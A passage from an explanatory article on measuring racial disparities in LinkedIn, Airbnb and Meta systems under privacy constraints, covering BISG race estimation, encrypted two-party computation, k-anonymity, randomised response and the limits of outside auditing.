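The correction helped, but the version that follows the theory was slightly worse than no correction for two of the seven models. The simpler version did better by assuming that mistakes are unrelated to the decision, which is often untrue for address-based predictors.

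#### Do weak predictors protect privacy?

Three weak predictors can make one stronger predictor. With two groups and independent mistakes, three predictors that are each 69% accurate reach about 77% by majority vote:

0.69³ + 3 × 0.69² × 0.31 = 0.77

All three guesses agree for about 36% of people, and the shared guess is right for 92% of them. The correction requires the guesses' mistakes to be independent, but that independence also makes the combined guesses reveal more about individuals. If the mistakes overlap, voting reveals less, but the correction becomes unreliable.

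Zhu and colleagues also offer a formal privacy guarantee. If every person's label has a 40% chance of being wrong, ε is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, for one prediction and 1.2 for three independent predictions. But a name-based predictor always gives the same name the same label, so a person it labels correctly has no chance of being mislabelled, and low average accuracy gives them no such guarantee. The guarantee requires added noise, as in randomised response.

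In a second test, on photographs of celebrities, they did add noise, which reduced a gender classifier's accuracy from 92.55% to 58.45%. The uncorrected gap was then off by 78%, and the two corrected versions by 9% and 20%. However, they simulated the other two predictors, so the test does not show that three suitable real ones exist. A company that did this would also have to run the accurate classifier on every photograph before adding the noise.

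### How LinkedIn combines encrypted data

LinkedIn uses AI to recommend jobs, rank content and help recruiters search for candidates. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tests such systems for racial gaps.

About 6% of US members have stated their race in a voluntary survey, and they differ from other members. Among respondents, 34.6% of white members and 33.4% of Black members held senior roles, compared with the new system's estimates of 23.3% and 21.9% for a random sample of US members. Adjusting the survey results statistically gave the right direction for gaps but not a reliable size. The researchers therefore use BISG, with surnames and ZIP codes, to cover the members who did not answer.

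A testing team holds the race probabilities, and a product team holds the outcomes of the AI system under test. Two kinds of encryption let them combine the data without showing it to each other.

*Commutative encryption* gives the same result whichever team encrypts first. Once both teams have encrypted each copy of a member ID, the copies match, so the teams can pair their records without revealing the IDs.

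*Additive homomorphic encryption* lets one team do arithmetic on numbers it cannot read. Suppose the product team encrypts the outcomes of three members, which are 1, 0 and 1. The testing team thinks these members belong to group *b* with probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 0.6. It multiplies each encrypted outcome by the member's probability and adds the results, which gives an encrypted 1.3. The probabilities add up to 1.6, so the weighted estimate for group *b* is 1.3 divided by 1.6, or 81%. Before the product team decrypts anything, the testing team multiplies both totals by the same secret number. This hides the 1.3 and the 1.6 from the product team without changing the estimate, because the secret number cancels in the division.

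A full measurement has seven steps:

1. The testing team randomises the survey answers, calculates BISG probabilities and caps those that are nearly certain.
2. It encrypts its member IDs and probabilities, sends them to the product team and deletes its readable table.
3. The product team adds its own encryption to the IDs, shuffles the rows and sends them back.
4. The product team also sends its own table of encrypted IDs and encrypted outcomes.
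5. The testing team adds its encryption to those IDs, matches the two tables and deletes all the IDs.
6. It decrypts the probabilities, which no longer have IDs attached, and uses them to add up the encrypted outcomes.
7. The product team decrypts the totals and calculates the result for each group.

Each team creates its own keys, holds them only in memory and destroys them after the session. Neither team sees a readable row that combines a member's identity, race probabilities and outcome.

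#### Where the protection is weaker

Osoba and colleagues say that neither team can link a matched row back to a member. This may be too strong, because a surname and ZIP code can produce a distinctive set of six probabilities. The testing team could recalculate these from members' names and addresses, and that team might then learn who was in the product team's data, though the outcomes would remain encrypted.

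Because the final totals contain no added noise, comparing two measurements that differ by a single member could reveal something about that member. LinkedIn relies on rules to prevent this, including legal approval and a minimum number of people in each test.

Randomised response protects only the survey answers. For *k* racial categories, the software keeps the true answer with probability

*e*^ε / (*e*^ε + *k* − 1)

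LinkedIn uses six categories and sets ε to 4.5. Since *e*^4.5 is about 90, the software keeps 90/95 of the answers and changes the other 5.26%. A recorded answer can therefore be 90 times as likely for one true race as for another, compared with 3 times in the lending example. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that this is weak protection by itself and say that encryption and prompt deletion provide most of the protection. LinkedIn also deletes the altered answers after each run. If it draws new noise every time, as the deletion implies, the formal guarantee weakens with each measurement.

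Capping disguises which members answered the survey. A survey answer gives one category a probability of 1, which would stand out among BISG estimates. When a probability exceeds 0.825, the software lowers it by a small random amount and spreads the difference over the other categories. For about 90% of members, the highest BISG probability is below that threshold, so capping doesn't change most estimates. It gives little privacy to a member whose race BISG predicts with high probability, because a slightly lower probability still points to the same group.

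#### What the tests found

One test of a system that ranks members compared a combined group of Black, Hispanic and Native American members with everyone else, because the data could not support a separate comparison for every pair of groups. The system would be underrating a group if its members repeatedly turned out to be more relevant than the members of the other group ranked just above them. Osoba and colleagues found no statistically significant sign of this in the top six ranks.

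The other test covered a system that recommends items to members. The quality of its recommendations did not differ significantly between the six racial groups. But every group scored less than 80% of the average for the full test data, which could not happen if the groups together included everyone in that data. The researchers think this happened because they had to leave out members outside the US, for whom BISG does not work, and members in some states with restrictive privacy laws.

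These results are weak evidence that the systems treat groups equally. Osoba and colleagues note that the weighted estimate shrinks towards zero when BISG is unsure about many members. Their confidence intervals also don't account for errors in the race estimates. They test for a gap by checking whether the intervals overlap, which is lenient because intervals can overlap even when the difference between the groups is significant.

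The encrypted arithmetic was accurate to within 0.0003 on artificial data with known answers. But testing and debugging it took at least ten times the resources needed for a comparable system without two parties.

Other countries would also need different race estimates, and auditors would still have to decide which groups to compare even if the data were encrypted. Osoba and colleagues point out that EU members do not share a definition of ethnicity, and that the relevant distinctions, such as Roma descent or migration status, vary between them.

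### Airbnb's Project Lighthouse

Airbnb, the home-rental platform, began Project Lighthouse in 2020 to find out whether guests of some races have more trouble booking a stay in the US. It measures perceived race, because a host who discriminates acts on the race a guest appears to be. Staff at an outside partner look at each guest's profile photo and first name and assign a race. They are not allowed to use software to do this.

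*Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) explains how Airbnb keeps race labels separate from guests' accounts. Removing the account number is not enough, because a guest's booking history can still identify them. If only one guest had 11 acceptances and 1 rejection, an employee with access to booking records could find that guest's row and see the race label.

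Airbnb alters guests' rows so that each one is identical to at least *k* − 1 others, a property called *k*-anonymity. In the paper's example, one guest has 1 acceptance and 1 rejection, and another has 1 acceptance and 2 rejections. Both rows become 1 acceptance and 1.5 rejections. Airbnb removes guests from the data if their histories are too unusual to group with others.

Airbnb then gives each row a random number and encrypts a file of those numbers, names and photos so that only the partner can open it. The partner returns the row numbers and the perceived races. If everyone in a set has the same race, anyone who knows that a guest is in the set can infer the guest's race, so Airbnb changes one label at random. Finally, it removes the row numbers, and it deletes the stored rows after 30 days.

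This hides race less reliably than differential privacy would. In a set of five guests, four can still have the same label, so an insider could make a good guess about any of them. Basu and colleagues accept this risk because they aim to stop anyone from learning race with certainty on a large scale, and someone targeting a few guests can already look at their photos. They rejected BISG because internal research found it too inaccurate to measure the gap precisely.

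Simulations suggest that anonymising the data reduces precision only slightly. The smallest change in the gap that Airbnb could reliably detect grew by at most 0.25 percentage points with sets of 5 or 10 guests, and by 0.25 to 0.5 points with sets of 100.

According to Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024), guests whom the partner perceived as Black booked 91.4% of the stays they tried to reserve in 2021 and 94.8% in 2023. For guests perceived as white, the rate rose from 94.1% to 96.2%. The gap fell from 2.7 percentage points to 1.4. Fortune (2022) reported that the 2021 figures came from a random sample of 750,000 reservation requests.

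The improvement looks smaller when measured by failed bookings. From 2021 to 2023, the failure rate fell from 8.6% to 5.2% for Black guests and from 5.9% to 3.8% for white guests. Black guests were 46% more likely than white guests to have a booking fail in 2021, and still 37% more likely in 2023.

Airbnb attributes the progress partly to changes that let more guests book without a host's approval and reminded hosts to answer requests, but it does not separate the effects of these changes from other causes. In September 2026, Airbnb's website still offered the 2024 update, whose results end in 2023.

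### Meta's Variance Reduction System

Meta's system measures the gap and also changes who sees an ad. According to the Justice Department's case page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the system resulted from a 2022 settlement of a federal complaint that Meta's housing ads discriminated by race, sex and other attributes.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe how it works. Meta uses BISG to estimate users' race and gives a user a racial label when one group's probability passes 50%. It compares the racial mix of an ad's views with the mix of all ad views among the people eligible to see it:

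variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

If two groups each make up half of the eligible views but receive 40% and 60% of the ad's views, the variance is 10%. Meta adds noise to the counts before calculating the variance. Software then raises or lowers the bids that determine which users see the ad. It receives a numerical summary of each user instead of a racial label.

Under the agreed targets, 81.0% of housing ads with at least 1,000 views must have a variance of at most 10% for estimated race. The target counts ads instead of views, so Meta could in principle meet it while ignoring the largest campaigns. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views. There is no evidence that Meta has done this.

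#### Who can check it

The consulting firm Guidehouse reviews Meta's compliance. Meta proposed the firm, with the government's consent, and pays it. The Justice Department said Meta must provide any information needed to verify compliance. But Imana and colleagues found that Guidehouse receives only totals for each ad and recalculates the variance from them, so it has little ability to detect wrong counts.

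The noise adds to this problem. Meta has not disclosed ε, even to the reviewer, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a discrepancy comes from the privacy protection or from an error. Imana and colleagues also question why BISG estimates need to be protected from a reviewer, since anyone with a person's surname and ZIP code can calculate them.

They tested the system by buying 36 pairs of identical ads, declaring one of each pair as housing to switch the system on. Facebook does not report viewers' race, so for the tests by race they uploaded lists of Black voters from some parts of North Carolina and white voters from others, then inferred race from where the ads appeared. In all 18 of those tests, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it.

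That result is less decisive than it looks because Imana and colleagues did not know the eligible mix. They estimated it by averaging the system's own results, which makes those results look closer to the target. Still, the change was large. Across all 36 pairs, ads using the system reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.0%.

Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, but it seems to have less effect on them. When the researchers declared a hair-product ad as a housing ad, about 43% of its viewers were Black, close to their estimate of the Black share of the eligible audience. When they declared it as a job or credit ad, 55% to 60% of its viewers were Black, compared with 60% to 65% without the system.

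The Justice Department says the settlement provided for court oversight until June 27, 2026. The department's case page lists reviews only up to December 2024, and it is unclear whether Meta has kept the system running since the oversight was due to end.

### What remains unanswered

| | LinkedIn | Airbnb | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who estimates race | A company team, using BISG | An outside partner's staff, using photos and first names | The company, using BISG |
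| Form of the estimate | Six probabilities | One label | One label |
| Data behind the final figures | Encrypted outcomes and race probabilities without IDs, deleted after each run | Anonymised rows, deleted after 30 days | Counts of views by group, with noise added |
| Who can check | No outside auditor named | Outside experts commented on the design, but no auditor named for the results | A reviewer that Meta pays, and researchers who buy test ads |

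None of the three procedures includes asking people for permission before estimating their race. LinkedIn's survey respondents volunteered their answers, but other members did not choose to take part. Quick deletion limits lasting records, but people could still object to having their race guessed at all.

Small groups are also hard to measure. Suppose 1% of people belong to a group and the software keeps each answer with probability 0.75, as in the lending example. About 25.5% of records would then list that group, nearly all wrongly. Even with 10,000 answers, the corrected share would have a margin of error of about 1.7 points, so the auditor could not tell whether the group existed. With LinkedIn's weaker noise, slightly more than half of the survey records listing such a group would still belong to people outside it.

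Companies often respond by merging groups, as LinkedIn did in its ranking test. Meta counts everyone who is not Black, Hispanic or white as "Other". A system that treats Native American or Asian users badly could pass such a test if it treats the rest of the merged group well.

Encryption between two teams of the same company protects members from a curious employee or a thief who gets only one team's data. The company already holds the names, addresses and survey answers, and encryption cannot stop it from using them in other ways. Outsiders have to trust that the company follows the published procedure.

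An independent body could take over the testing team's role. For the car-loan company, a trust could ask applicants their race and match their answers to the company's encrypted decisions. The company would learn the approval rate for each group but no applicant's answer, and the trust would not learn who got a loan. This would remove the need to guess race, but only for applicants willing to tell the trust.
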